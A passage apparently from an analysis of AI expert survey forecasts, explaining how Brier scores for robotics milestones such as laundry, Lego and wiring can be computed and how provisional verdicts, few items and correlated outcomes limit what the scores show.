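| 2023 | Lego and race | About 7 to 10 | About 2030 to 2033 |
| 2023 | Wiring | 17 | About October 2040 |

A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. The 2022 forecast for the race will therefore score 0.25 in 2032, even though the outcome is already known, and the forecasts for laundry and Lego will score the same in 2027. Looking at all 16 items whose 2022 median response was five years will be more useful. If respondents were well calibrated, about eight of them should be feasible by the summer of 2027.

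The fixed-years answers will be better for scoring single items because they give probabilities other than 50%. Their first ten-year periods end in the summer of 2032 for the 2022 survey and in October 2033 for the 2023 survey. Wiring can also be scored for the first time in October 2033, long before its 50% year.

### How much the scores can show

The laundry score is still provisional. A robot that met the standard in early 2027 would be strong evidence that laundry was already feasible in mid-2026. Its score would then drop from 0.81 to 0.01. If r is the probability that laundry was feasible by the cut-off, the expected score is

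0.81 − 0.8r.

A judge who puts r at 20% would expect a score of 0.65. The comparison between framings also depends on r. If the verdicts on Lego and the race stay the same, the fixed-probabilities framing has the better expected average when r is above about 27%.

A single disputed verdict also matters far more with three items than with 32. Reversing the verdict on a 90% forecast changes the average score by 0.27 with three items, compared with 0.025 with 32. Two careful people could reach different verdicts on laundry and so publish very different scores.

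The three items are not independent. Better robot hands, or better learning from demonstrations, would help with both laundry and Lego. Suppose the chances of success are 90% for laundry and 50% for Lego. The chance of both failing would be 5% if the two were independent, but 10% if laundry could fail only when Lego also failed. So two failures with a shared cause are weaker evidence of bad forecasting than two separate failures.

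The scores also apply to the median forecast, not to individual respondents. Grace and colleagues note that respondents often disagreed so widely that few of them could be close to the truth. Some respondents would therefore score much better on laundry than the median, and others worse.
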